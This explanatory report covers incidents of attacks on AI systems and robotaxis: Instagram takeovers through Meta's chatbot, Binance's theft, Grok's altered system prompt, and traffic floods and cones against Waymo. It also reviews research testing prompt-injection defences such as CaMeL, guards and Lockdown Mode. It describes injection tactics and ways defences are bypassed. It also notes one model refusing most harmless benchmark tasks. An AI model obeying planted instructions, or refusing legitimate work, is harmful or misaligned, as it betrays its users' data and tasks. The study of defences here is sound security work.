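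Most of what is known about the scale of the Instagram hacks comes from a breach notice that Meta filed with Maine's attorney general. Meta notified at least 20,225 people, including 30 in Maine, according to *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked by abusing its AI chatbot* (Whittaker, 2026). The attacks began around 17 April and continued until early June. The hackers could see an account's private messages and its owner's contact details and date of birth. Meta said it did not know what personal information, if any, they had looked at.

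Meta said in the notice that the assistant "worked properly and functioned as intended," and blamed a bug in separate code that should have checked that the email address belonged to the account. If so, the hackers may not have needed a prompt injection, because conventional software failed to refuse a plain request.

This explanation is plausible but doesn't rule out the chatbot as part of the cause. Meta had connected a chatbot that takes requests from strangers to a function that can hand over an account. This is the "confused deputy" problem that David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned about. A human support worker might have wondered why so many people wanted their codes sent to new addresses. Meta disabled the chatbot, removed the code that let it reset accounts and began checking its other chatbots, which suggests that the company saw the connection as part of the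 problem.

Early and later reports differ on whether the trick let hackers complete two-factor authentication, the extra login step that many accounts require. Tangermann (2026), in *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access to Other People's Instagram*, wrote on 1 June that it did, but according to Whittaker, it worked only on accounts without that step. Tangermann also cites messages between hackers, seen by the news site 404 Media, which suggest that the flaw had existed for several months. The assistant was less than three months old on 1 June, so the April date in the Maine filing may be a little late but can't be wrong by much.

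### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. An AI tool played a part, but people disagree about how large. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, summarises the company's incident report:

- In June, an engineer on the team responsible for Binance's wallets downloaded a compromised developer tool that he had found through a search engine. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and reset his credentials, but the hackers had already learned who his colleagues were.
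- In September, a second engineer, who was looking for a new job, heard from a supposed project director at a company that did not exist. After several interviews, including a video call with its "chief executive", he downloaded a coding test that contained malware.
- On 20 October, the hackers used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems.
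- Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that authorises payments from Binance's wallets. Within four minutes they had emptied five wallets of 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP, and then they moved on to others.

Constantin opens by saying that the hackers used the AI tool to take control of the wallets, but in this timeline the tool only helped them reach two more computers. The theft itself relied on credentials and a script. The first reports focused on the computers. Chowdhary (2026), in *Binance breach*, wrote on 30 October that the failure lay in the security of an engineer's laptop, not in cryptography. Landymore (2026) put the most blame on AI, in a Futurism article headlined *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*. Vibe coding means letting an AI write one's software.

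Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, takes a position between these views. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he calls the use of the victim's own AI the only new element. He lists the other steps as a poisoned download, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission, and says "None of it required a model". He considers this the first large incident in which the public record even gives reason to ask what hackers can do with a company's own AI tools. Cybore sells software that looks for suspicious activity in video calls, so Segal has a commercial interest in the threat of fake interviews, but his list matches Binance's timeline.

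The AI tool seems to have helped the hackers, but it was probably not essential. They had already compromised two engineers by older methods and had spent five months on the attack, so they would likely have found another way to reach the developers. Constantin's account does not make clear whether this was a prompt injection, in which the hackers planted text that made the tool act against its user. They may instead have used a hijacked computer to give the tool commands that appeared to come from an authorised employee, in which case better resistance to injection would not have helped.

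The sum stolen is easier to check than the method, because cryptocurrency transactions are public. By 3 November, Binance and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, or 45 per cent of the total. Binance promised to cover customers' losses. It said it had replenished 98 per cent of the affected token assets by 31 October, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026). *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn heist* (Cabral, 2026) adds that Binance rebuilt systems and withdrew the affected engineers' credentials. The FBI blames a North Korean group known as TraderTraitor, but North Korea denies the accusation.

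### The change to Grok's instructions

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions, such as ones about baseball. xAI said the next day that somebody had changed the chatbot's system prompt without authorisation in the early morning, to make it give a specific response on a political topic. The change had bypassed the company's normal review. xAI did not name the person.

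The attacker could edit the instructions that the model is trained to rank highest, so they didn't need a hostile web page or clever wording. One edit affected every conversation on the service. In a similar incident that February, an instruction told Grok to disregard sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had made that change without asking for approval.

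The May change failed as an attempt at bias because the output looked abnormal and users noticed within hours. If the instruction had applied only to questions about South Africa, many readers might have taken the answers for the model's ordinary opinion, and the instruction could have stayed in place much longer. Cases that become public are therefore likely to be the clumsy ones.

Grok's answers are well documented because it posted them publicly, but outsiders have only xAI's word that the change was unauthorised. The company had an obvious reason to prefer that explanation to a decision by its management. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review and have staff monitor the answers around the clock. Some of these remedies were easy for outsiders to check. These controls on people and software would work equally well for a system with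 no AI in it.

### Floods of traffic

The simplest way to take a chatbot offline is a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, which floods its servers with requests from many computers at once. This works on any website and doesn't exploit anything the model has learned, unlike the decoy problems that make a model reason for longer in laboratory tests.

ChatGPT suffered repeated outages on 8 and 9 November 2023. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, at first attributed them to the popularity of newly announced features. The company later reported a traffic pattern that looked like a DDoS attack. A group calling itself Anonymous Sudan claimed responsibility and gave political reasons, including OpenAI's links with Israel. In October 2024, American prosecutors announced charges against two Sudanese brothers accused of running the group, which had attacked many other organisations.

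On 27 January 2025, when its chatbot was at the top of Apple's American download chart, the Chinese company DeepSeek restricted new registrations and blamed large-scale malicious attacks. Its sudden popularity could have caused much of the same disruption, and a company may find it less embarrassing to blame attackers than a shortage of servers. But the Chinese security company QiAnXin also observed attacks on DeepSeek and identified two networks of hijacked devices that joined in a few days later. This makes DeepSeek's claim more credible, although it doesn't show how much of the disruption the attackers caused.

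In both cases people lost access for hours or had to wait to sign up, with no sign that the attackers had altered any answers. The main consequence for a business like the kitchen shop is that an attack on the AI company it rents from can take down its chatbot, even if the attacker isn't targeting the shop.

### Fifty cars on a dead-end street

Robotaxi services can also be flooded with requests. In July 2025, Riley Walz, a software engineer in San Francisco, gathered about 50 people on a dead-end street, and they all ordered cars from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Walz called it the first "Waymo DDoS". The cars arrived and waited in a long queue. According to Walz's posts, quoted in *Road to nowhere* (Bedigan, 2025), nobody got in, the cars left after about ten minutes, and Waymo charged each person a $5 no-show fee. The attack would have cost the group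 about $250 in total.

Waymo eventually stopped all rides within two blocks until the morning. This contained the problem, and Walz praised the company for it. But it also left everyone nearby without service for the night because of ten minutes of congestion, much as spending limits can cut off a chatbot's honest users. Walz counted only three or four human drivers who came across the queue, and said they laughed and drove round it.

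Each booking was valid on its own, so there was no false signal for Waymo to detect. Hong (2026), in *A San Francisco 'tech prankster' got 50 Waymos ordered onto the same street*, treats the stunt as a cybersecurity problem and notes that it happened despite California's requirement that operators follow federal guidance on vehicle cybersecurity. Calling it a cybersecurity problem fairly describes the effect, but the guidance mostly concerns people who break into a vehicle's electronics, and it is hard to see how it could have stopped 50 customers from using an app as intended. A limit on how many cars the service sends to one short street would be more relevant. In a statement quoted in Hoodline's *So-Called 'First Waymo DDoS' Attack Came from Same Tech Prankster Who Tracked* (2025), Waymo said it was always refining how it distributes cars at specific locations.

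The evidence for this case is mostly the account of its organiser, Walz, who also published photographs. He first posted about it in October, three months after it happened. SFist (2025) guessed that the street was near the Presidio, a park in the north-west of the city, while a Hoodline article labelled as AI-assisted places it near Coit Tower, a few kilometres to the east.

A queue of stationary robotaxis is also not proof of an attack. Gazetteer SF describes Waymo cars stuck in traffic one Fourth of July, when one man waited two hours near the Presidio. Waymo said that unplanned road closures had contributed to the congestion. No attacker was involved, and the delay was much longer than the one Walz caused.

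### Traffic cones

In July 2023, the San Francisco activist group Safe Street Rebel published a video showing how to disable a robotaxi by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet. The car treated the cone as a hazard and stayed where it was. The group called its campaign the "Week of Cone" and timed it to precede a state commission's vote on whether Waymo and its competitor Cruise could expand their services.

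*Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis with one simple trick* (Taylor, 2023) reports that the group objected to the cars, arguing that they blocked buses and emergency vehicles, added to traffic and recorded people in the street. The group told participants to choose empty cars and to place the cone gently. Cruise replied that the cones had little effect on its fleet, but that obstructing the cars could cause congestion. The commission postponed its vote and approved the expansion in August.

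The number of cars disabled is unclear. Activists had reason to overstate it to make the method look effective, while Cruise, which was waiting for permission to expand, had reason to understate it. The cars also caused many obstructions without being attacked. The city's fire chief said her department had logged 66 incidents with robotaxis since May 2022, in which cars had driven over hoses, blocked fire engines or entered the scene of a fire.

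It is sensible for a car to stay still when there is an object on its bonnet, so the activists exploited a safety feature more than a mistake. A developer could train the car to drive with a cone on its bonnet, but that might be dangerous if the object were something else. Sending someone to remove the cone is easier, but each removal takes time and money.

### The Denver case and the law

Waymo began to offer rides in Denver in September 2026. Since then, a man has repeatedly stopped a Toyota in front of its cars, trapped them with cones and thrown eggs at them. Waymo counts at least 30 episodes, according to Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026). Police have pictures of him and of the car, which belongs to a company that leases vehicles to Lyft drivers. This suggests that he may resent the competition, but nobody has identified him or established his motive.

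A spokesman for Denver's prosecutors at first told the *Denver Post*, "Because there was no damage, we don't believe that a crime was committed" (quoted in Tangermann, 2026, *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*). The eggs could be washed off, and the prosecutors apparently gave little weight to the time the cars spent trapped. Waymo disagreed, because it had to take cars out of service and pay about $2,000 for cleaning. The spokesman later said that officials were collecting evidence of possible damage and looking for the best legal way to stop the man. On 3 December, Stumpf reported in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* that they were still investigating whether he had committed a crime.

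In August 2025, damage also led San Francisco prosecutors to charge a 45-year-old man over four incidents of vandalism against Waymo cars. According to Hoodline, he allegedly began by putting traffic cones on the sensors and escalated to stamping through windscreens while passengers were inside. Broken glass is easy to charge as vandalism, and frightened passengers make a case more urgent.

An interruption that causes no damage is harder to fit under existing law, which was written for vehicles with a driver who could have moved the cones. Colorado has an offence of obstructing a street, which requires no damage, but a court might have to decide whether boxing in one car obstructs the street or only the car. Computer fraud laws usually require unauthorised access, and Walz's helpers used ordinary accounts and paid their fees. A company can sue for its losses, but $2,000 is hardly worth a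 lawsuit, even if the company knows whom to sue.

### Attacks on sensors

If a court finds that the San Francisco man put cones on Waymo's sensors, as alleged, that would count as a malicious attack on the sensors of a vehicle in public service. But cones only block a sensor, and none of the robotaxi cases above involved sensor spoofing.

Spoofing also affects aircraft. Since 2023, airline crews have frequently reported false satellite positions near war zones, where armed forces transmit misleading signals to confuse drones and missiles. The signals deceive a conventional receiver, and the crew can use other instruments to detect the error. These reports show that people will use spoofing on a large scale when they have a military reason, but they are little evidence of whether anyone would attack a robotaxi with a laser.

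A spoofing attack on a robotaxi might also be hard to recognise. If a car brakes for an obstacle that isn't there, a passenger can't tell a false laser echo from a software error, and the roadside equipment may be gone within minutes. Confirming an attack would take the raw sensor recordings, which the operator holds. Anyone who walks past can photograph a cone or a broken windscreen. The public record would therefore probably contain more cone attacks than laser attacks even if the two were equally common. Cone attacks are almost certainly more common, because a cone costs next to nothing and requires no skill.

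### What incident reports can establish

One well-documented case is enough to prove that a kind of harm is possible. The Instagram takeovers showed that a chatbot with access to accounts is a real danger. The reports also show that simple methods can be enough. Hackers took thousands of accounts by asking a chatbot for them, and activists stopped robotaxis with cones. Researchers' more elaborate attacks may still matter in future, but an attacker has little reason to use them while a plain request works.

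The Denver attacks show clearly why incident reports can't give a rate of attack. Waymo counted at least 30 episodes there, but its investigator had reported only seven to the police, even though its cars are covered in cameras. Police records alone would therefore have missed most of them. Calculating a rate also requires a total to divide by, such as miles driven. Stumpf says Waymo drives about 4 million autonomous miles a week across all its cities, but that figure can't be used to work out a rate for Denver, where the service is new and one man seems to be responsible for every case.

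Whether an attack becomes public depends on the law as well as the attacker. Maine requires companies to report breaches of personal data, and that requirement brought to light the minimum number of Instagram victims. No comparable rule would have required xAI to disclose a biased prompt, or the kitchen shop to disclose that a planted review had biased its recommendations. Data theft is therefore probably over-represented in the public record compared with bias.

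Victims may also have personal reasons to keep quiet. Segal notes that an engineer who suspects a job interview was fake can't report it without admitting to job hunting on a company laptop. He has no evidence that anyone at Binance kept quiet for this reason, but the incentive exists at any company. He recommends that companies promise in advance not to punish anyone who comes forward.

Other people have reasons to publicise what they find. Aim Security sells protection for AI systems, so it benefits when a flaw with a memorable name gets attention. Microsoft confirmed EchoLeak, but this incentive helps to explain why a flaw that had no victims became better known than many actual thefts. Companies also publicise their successes. OECD's *Binance's AI Systems Block Billions in Crypto Scams and Fraud* (2026), an entry in its public monitor of AI incidents, repeats figures according to which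 Binance's AI had blocked $10.53 billion in risky funds and 22.9 million scam attempts in a little over a year. The entry dates from May, a month before the hackers compromised the first engineer.

Such entries make the monitor unsuitable for counting attacks. OECD's *Trust Wallet Launches AI Agent Kit for Autonomous Crypto Transactions* (2026) describes a new product that lets AI agents make cryptocurrency payments, and mentions only plausible future harm. The monitor reasonably records possible hazards, so a rise in its total could come from more attacks, more product launches or more press coverage. Anyone counting attacks has to read each entry and separate the cases with a victim from those with only a warning.

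## Trials of defences for chatbots and agents

Incident reports seldom show whether a better defence would have stopped the attack. Researchers can find out by attacking the same system with and without the defence. They also need to count how many of the user's own tasks the system still completes.

### Where a defence can act

Suppose someone plants a line in a review telling the kitchen shop's chatbot to email a customer's address to a stranger. The shop and its AI company can intervene at four points.

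| Family of defence | When it acts | What happens to the planted line |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model to rank instructions by source | While the model processes its input | The model reads the line and, if the training works, doesn't follow it |
| Marking or filtering untrusted text | Before the model reads the text | Software labels the line as data, rewrites it or removes it |
| Isolating untrusted text | When the system decides what to do | A model without tools reads the line, and another model that never sees it chooses the actions |
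| Limiting permissions or asking the user to confirm | Just before a tool runs | Software blocks the email or asks somebody to approve it |

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, point out that training, marking and filtering generally rely on behaviour a model has learned, so they offer no hard guarantee. Isolation and permission limits are ordinary software around the model, and can work even if a malicious review completely deceives it. Token budgets, which protect against runaway costs, are also permission limits.

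### Twelve defences against determined attackers

The most thorough test of training, marking and filtering is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025). It tested adaptive attacks against 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The attacks got past all 12, with success rates above 90 per cent against most.

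Ten of the tests concerned prompt injection:

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to resist injected instructions | 96% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 100% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classify text as safe or unsafe | Above 90% for each |
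| PIGuard | Classifies text as safe or unsafe | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |
| Data Sentinel | Tests whether the text stops a model from repeating a secret key | Bypassed in every case |

The other two defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are meant to stop users from obtaining harmful content. Attacks succeeded 98 per cent of the time against RPO and 100 per cent of the time against Circuit Breakers.

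The earlier figures were far lower. Meta SecAlign had reported a 2 per cent success rate for AgentDojo's fixed attacks. Nasr and colleagues saw rates as low as 1 per cent when they ran the fixed attacks against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching.

More than 500 people also took part in an online contest against some of the defences. In a selected set of scenarios, an automated attacker succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded in every scenario. The comparison slightly favours the humans because it compares one program with the best result from many people.

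These rates are for an attacker with plenty of computing power who can refine a text over many attempts. When attacking a filter, the automated attacker also received its confidence score after each attempt, which someone attacking a commercial chatbot would rarely see. Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could fail and did not measure how much effort a real attacker would need. They also used different tests for different defences, so the table is not evidence that PIGuard is better than PromptGuard.

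Filters may still be worth having, because Nasr and colleagues expect them to stop some unsophisticated attacks, and most of the injections researchers have found on the public web are unsophisticated. Training probably helps too, judging by the large differences between models in the 2026 injection contest. But the shop shouldn't trust either defence enough to let its chatbot issue unlimited refunds.

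None of the 12 defences used isolation or strict permission limits. Five of the researchers had also helped to design CaMeL, the isolation system described below, so it would be useful for people with no stake in CaMeL to attack it equally hard.

### Why a fixed test set overstates protection

A fixed test set is a list of attack texts, usually ones that worked on an earlier model. Developers often use similar texts to build the defence, so the test partly measures whether the defence recognises attacks like those used to build it.

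An attack success rate averaged over texts the tester chose can understate the risk from an attacker who searches for the most effective text. Suppose there are 20 ways to word an injected instruction and a filter recognises 19 of them. If the test set uses each wording equally often, the attack success rate is 5 per cent. An attacker who can see whether an attack worked needs at most 20 attempts to find the wording that gets through, and can then use it every time.

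A low attack success rate may be due to the model rather than the defence. Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo for teams of agents and ran 949 attacked tasks on each of five models. With no added defence, attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 in 36.1 per cent of tasks and against GPT-5.5 in none. Even a useless defence added to GPT-5.5 would therefore have scored 0 per cent. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding from this result that GPT-5.5 is immune.

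Old benchmarks can also distort measurements of how much a defence impairs normal use. In the same experiment, Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks when no attack was present. Peters-Gill and colleagues suspect that the model associated the benchmark's setting with attacks. If so, its low completion rate is weak evidence of how it would treat a real customer.

An adaptive test is much better evidence, but Nasr and colleagues argue that any experiment can at most fail to show that a defence is broken.

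### What filters and permission limits cost

*CT0* (2026) shows that an attack success rate can be misleading on its own. It compares several guards, programs that screen an agent's work, on 32 AgentDojo tasks and two fixed attacks. Without a guard, the agent completed 23 of the 32 tasks when nobody attacked it, and the attacker succeeded in 16 of 64 attempts. One guard model cut successful attacks to 4 but also cut completed tasks to 13. Another cut successful attacks to 2, and the agent still completed 22 tasks.

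The simplest guard searched for fixed patterns of text and stopped all 64 attacks. But with it the agent completed only 18 of the 64 tasks under attack, compared with 42 when it had no guard. A shop that looked only at successful attacks would have chosen this guard, even though it would have helped an attacker who only wanted to interrupt the shop's service.

Limits on what an agent may do can also reduce how many tasks it completes. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), strict limits reduced task completion on AgentDojo by 13.9 percentage points, and an interactive version reduced it by 8.6. Limits are less effective when the attacker wants the same type of action as the user, which happened in 14 of the cases that *Bounded Agents* examines. If the user has asked an agent to pay a bill, for example, the agent needs permission to make payments, and a rule that only restricts types of action won't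 prevent a payment to the wrong payee.

The agent can ask the user to approve each payment, but people get tired of answering, and Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, worries that they will end up saying yes to everything. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, suggest letting an agent read public or open material freely, asking for a quick confirmation before some changes to the user's own files, and requiring stronger approval for anything irreversible, such as a bank transfer. This seems sensible, but they haven't shown that it keeps users attentive.

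### One request through CaMeL

CaMeL, an isolation design that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, builds on the Dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. The pattern divides the work between two language models. A privileged model plans the actions and never reads untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools.

Willison explains CaMeL with the example of a user's request to send Bob the document he asked for at the last meeting. The document's name and Bob's email address are in the meeting notes, which an attacker may have altered. The privileged model receives the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, then writes a short program in a restricted form of the programming language Python. Separate software, called the interpreter, runs the program one step at a time.

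| Step in the plan | What carries it out | Where the result comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Find the notes of the last meeting | Notes tool | The notes |
| Extract the document's name | Quarantined model | The notes |
| Extract Bob's email address | Quarantined model | The notes |
| Fetch the document | File tool | The user's files, using a name from the notes |
| Send the document to the address | Email tool, if the rules allow it | |

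The interpreter attaches labels, called capabilities, to every value. These record where the value came from and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). Anything calculated from the notes inherits their label. Before a tool runs, a rule written for that tool checks the labels and allows or denies the call.

An attacker who can edit the notes might add an instruction to forward all the user's email to a stranger. The instruction may well affect the quarantined model's output, but that model can't send email, and the privileged model never receives the instruction. The plan has no step for forwarding email, so none is forwarded.

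A better attack replaces Bob's address with the attacker's. The plan itself is then harmless, but one of its values is false, so the original Dual LLM pattern would have sent the document to the attacker. CaMeL labels the address as coming from the notes, and its rule for the email tool permits only trusted recipients. If the user doesn't already trust the address, the interpreter can stop and ask.

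The attacker could also change the document's name. If Bob isn't allowed to read the substitute, a rule based on the reader labels can block the email. If Bob is allowed to read both documents, he may receive the wrong one, because sending it breaks no rule.

### What CaMeL guarantees

Peters-Gill and colleagues call CaMeL's main guarantee control-flow integrity. Untrusted text can't add an action to the plan or change the order of the steps. It can influence which branch the program takes, but only among branches the privileged model has already written. Well-written rules for each tool add protection against false values.

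This is much stronger than a filter's record on known attacks, but CaMeL's designers did not prove it formally. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found gaps in how the interpreter tracks secrets. When a step changes a value because of secret information, CaMeL labels the value as secret. If the secret makes the program skip that step, the value stays unlabelled, even though skipping the step also reveals something about the secret. A program could then use that value to decide whether to send an email, which would tell the recipient, for example, whether a bank balance is above a certain sum.

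CaMeL also tries again when a plan fails, and the code that does this is outside the part that tracks secrets. Each attempt can reveal one yes-or-no answer, depending on whether a rule blocked it. Since *n* such answers distinguish 2^*n* possibilities, 20 attempts could identify one balance among about a million. An attacker would still need a plan with the right kind of steps, so these are weaknesses in the guarantee more than easy ways to steal money. Garby and colleagues built a system without these gaps and checked its security proof with Lean.

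A more practical problem arises when agents give each other work. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked them to send Julie a summary of some job applications. An attacker had planted in the database an instruction to email the data to an outsider. The coordinating agent correctly treated the summary as untrusted, but included it in its message to the agent that sends notifications. That agent treated the whole message as its user's request, so it followed the planted instruction and sent the data to the outsider as well as to Julie.

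The solution was to send instructions and data separately, so that the receiving agent's planner sees only the instructions. On the adapted AgentDojo, the average attack success rate across the five models was 12.9 per cent without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent when each agent had its own CaMeL protection, and zero with separate channels. Because the attacks were fixed, the zero success rate is weaker evidence of security than the separation itself.

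### How many tasks CaMeL loses

CaMeL's completion rate on AgentDojo was 67 per cent by an early figure. Other teams later measured lower rates with its rules on. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports running an adapted version of CaMeL on the whole benchmark. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL three times on each of the 16 banking tasks, with its rules on and off.

| Test | Rules for tools | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful attacks |
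|---|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw*, all of AgentDojo | Adapted version | 29 of 97 (30%) | 0 of 629 |
| Garby and colleagues, GPT-5.2 | Off | 32 of 48 (67%) | 1 of 240 |
| Garby and colleagues, GPT-5.2 | On | 18 of 48 (38%) | 0 of 231 |
| Garby and colleagues, MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 34 of 48 (71%) | 4 of 382 |
| Garby and colleagues, MiMo-v2.5 | On | 18 of 48 (38%) | 0 of 357 |

Both teams were promoting their own systems and had little reason to get the best performance out of CaMeL. The banking percentages are also rough, because they come from only 16 different tasks. Still, it is fairly clear that the rules block a lot of legitimate work. Many banking tasks require passing information from an untrusted file, such as the amount of a bill, to the payment tool, which the rules are designed to prevent.

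In a test with industrial maintenance data, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that even with the rules switched off, CaMeL reduced task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. Most failures occurred because the privileged model had to write its program before seeing any results. An ordinary agent can change its plan when it finds an unexpected message, but CaMeL can only follow a branch already in its program. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, so isolation may reduce task completion less when models plan better.

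Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to isolate, because they normally look at the screen before every click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model plan in advance for many possible screens. The plans averaged about 41 tool calls, compared with 5 on AgentDojo. The method kept up to 57 per cent of the performance of leading models.

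Garby and colleagues tried to recover some of the lost tasks by letting the planner approve certain uses of untrusted data before the agent reads it. With GPT-5.2, their agent completed 36 of 48 banking tasks. Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to make the payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file with a false payment request. Without the planner's approval, both attacks would have failed, but the agent also couldn't have paid a genuine bill in the file.

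Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses a paper that is open about this trade-off and recommends agents that can't carry out arbitrary tasks. This is probably good advice for the kitchen shop, whose chatbot needs to handle orders, refunds and questions about kettles, and could use a few fixed plans for these.

### What isolation leaves open

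CaMeL, like the monitor in Dongol's theorem, does little against a false but plausible answer. Fake reviews can change the quarantined model's summary of which kettle is most reliable, and the plan shows that summary to the customer.

Tallam and Miller add that CaMeL does not inspect the final answer. A planted instruction that can't control a tool may therefore still appear in a summary, where a person might follow it. They propose checking answers for suspicious instructions and links, but this check would have the same weaknesses as other filters and would miss ordinary false claims, such as one about a kettle.

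An attacker can also exploit a branch the plan needs. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The plan included a step for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicked the fake one and went to the attacker's website. Comparing the screen image with the page's code, or checking with a second model, can catch some of these tricks, but neither is guaranteed to work.

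CaMeL treats the user's requests as trusted, which suits a personal assistant better than a shop's chatbot, where the user is a customer who may be the attacker. If a customer asks for somebody else's refund, the privileged model treats the request as legitimate. The shop therefore needs permission limits, such as a refund tool that accepts only the logged-in customer's orders.

### Google's layers and OpenAI's Lockdown Mode

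Large developers combine several of these defences. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how Google protects the Gemini assistant in products such as Gmail and Docs. Google trains Gemini to ignore instructions embedded in data, and uses classifiers and separately instructed language models to detect attacks. Fixed rules remove dangerous web addresses, restrict which tools can run after others and require users to confirm some actions.

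Google responds to a new attack first with fixed rules, because it can change them faster than it can retrain a model. It collects attacks from its own testers, automated attackers, outside researchers who receive rewards, and public reports. It then generates variations on these attacks, using some variations to train its defences and others to test them. It runs each test in the actual products, with and without the new defence.

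This is a sound way to measure whether a change helps against known kinds of attack. The test cases are variations on attacks Google has already found, so good results could overstate protection against new kinds, though the continual search for new attacks should reduce the problem. Gavish writes that indirect injection is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on". He says that Gemini has become better at ignoring injections but gives no success rates, so outsiders can't judge how much better.

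OpenAI offers a stricter setting, Lockdown Mode, for people who would lose more in an attack. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it for organisations in February, and OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts in June. It turns off or limits features that connect ChatGPT to the outside world, including Agent Mode, Deep Research, live connections to other services, file downloads and images in answers. ChatGPT can still read web pages, but only copies that OpenAI has stored, so an injection can't send private data in a request to an attacker's site.

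Lockdown Mode limits permissions to guard against data theft. Willison describes a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Lockdown Mode restricts outside communication but leaves the other two mostly in place. OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* acknowledges that injections can still appear in stored web pages and uploaded files. Willison (2026) quotes its warning that they "could still affect the behavior or accuracy of a response". The setting therefore protects users better against data theft than against biased answers.

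*Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (The Hacker News, November 2026) described a flaw in ChatGPT's web-page previews that let data out despite Lockdown Mode. The security company Check Point found the flaw, and OpenAI fixed it on 18 September.

OpenAI says most users don't need the setting. It also puts "Elevated Risk" labels on some features, such as internet access for its coding assistant. Users must then decide whether to use a labelled feature, though they may know much less than OpenAI about how often attacks succeed.

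### What Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act will require some protection against these attacks for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applications. The kitchen shop's support chatbot would probably not be classed as high-risk.

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires providers to design a high-risk system with an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. The system must resist outsiders who try to change its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its weaknesses. Where appropriate, providers must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks such as data and model poisoning, adversarial examples and breaches of confidentiality.

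The article describes adversarial examples as inputs designed to cause a model to make mistakes. It doesn't mention prompt injection by name, but the description would fit a prompt injection well, such as hidden text in a résumé that tells a screening system to give full marks.

After recent changes to the Act, Article 15 applies to high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, from 2 December 2027, and to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I from 2 August 2028.

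It is less clear how a provider will show that its protection is adequate. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, a legal and technical analysis, finds shortcomings in these provisions. Article 15 sets no maximum attack success rate and asks the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks for accuracy and robustness. If regulators accept a score on a public list of attacks, a provider could pass with a defence like Meta SecAlign, even though the attack success rate against it rose from 2 to 96 per cent once the attackers adapted. Regulators could avoid this by asking for tests in which the attackers know the defence, and for a count of the ordinary tasks the system still completes.
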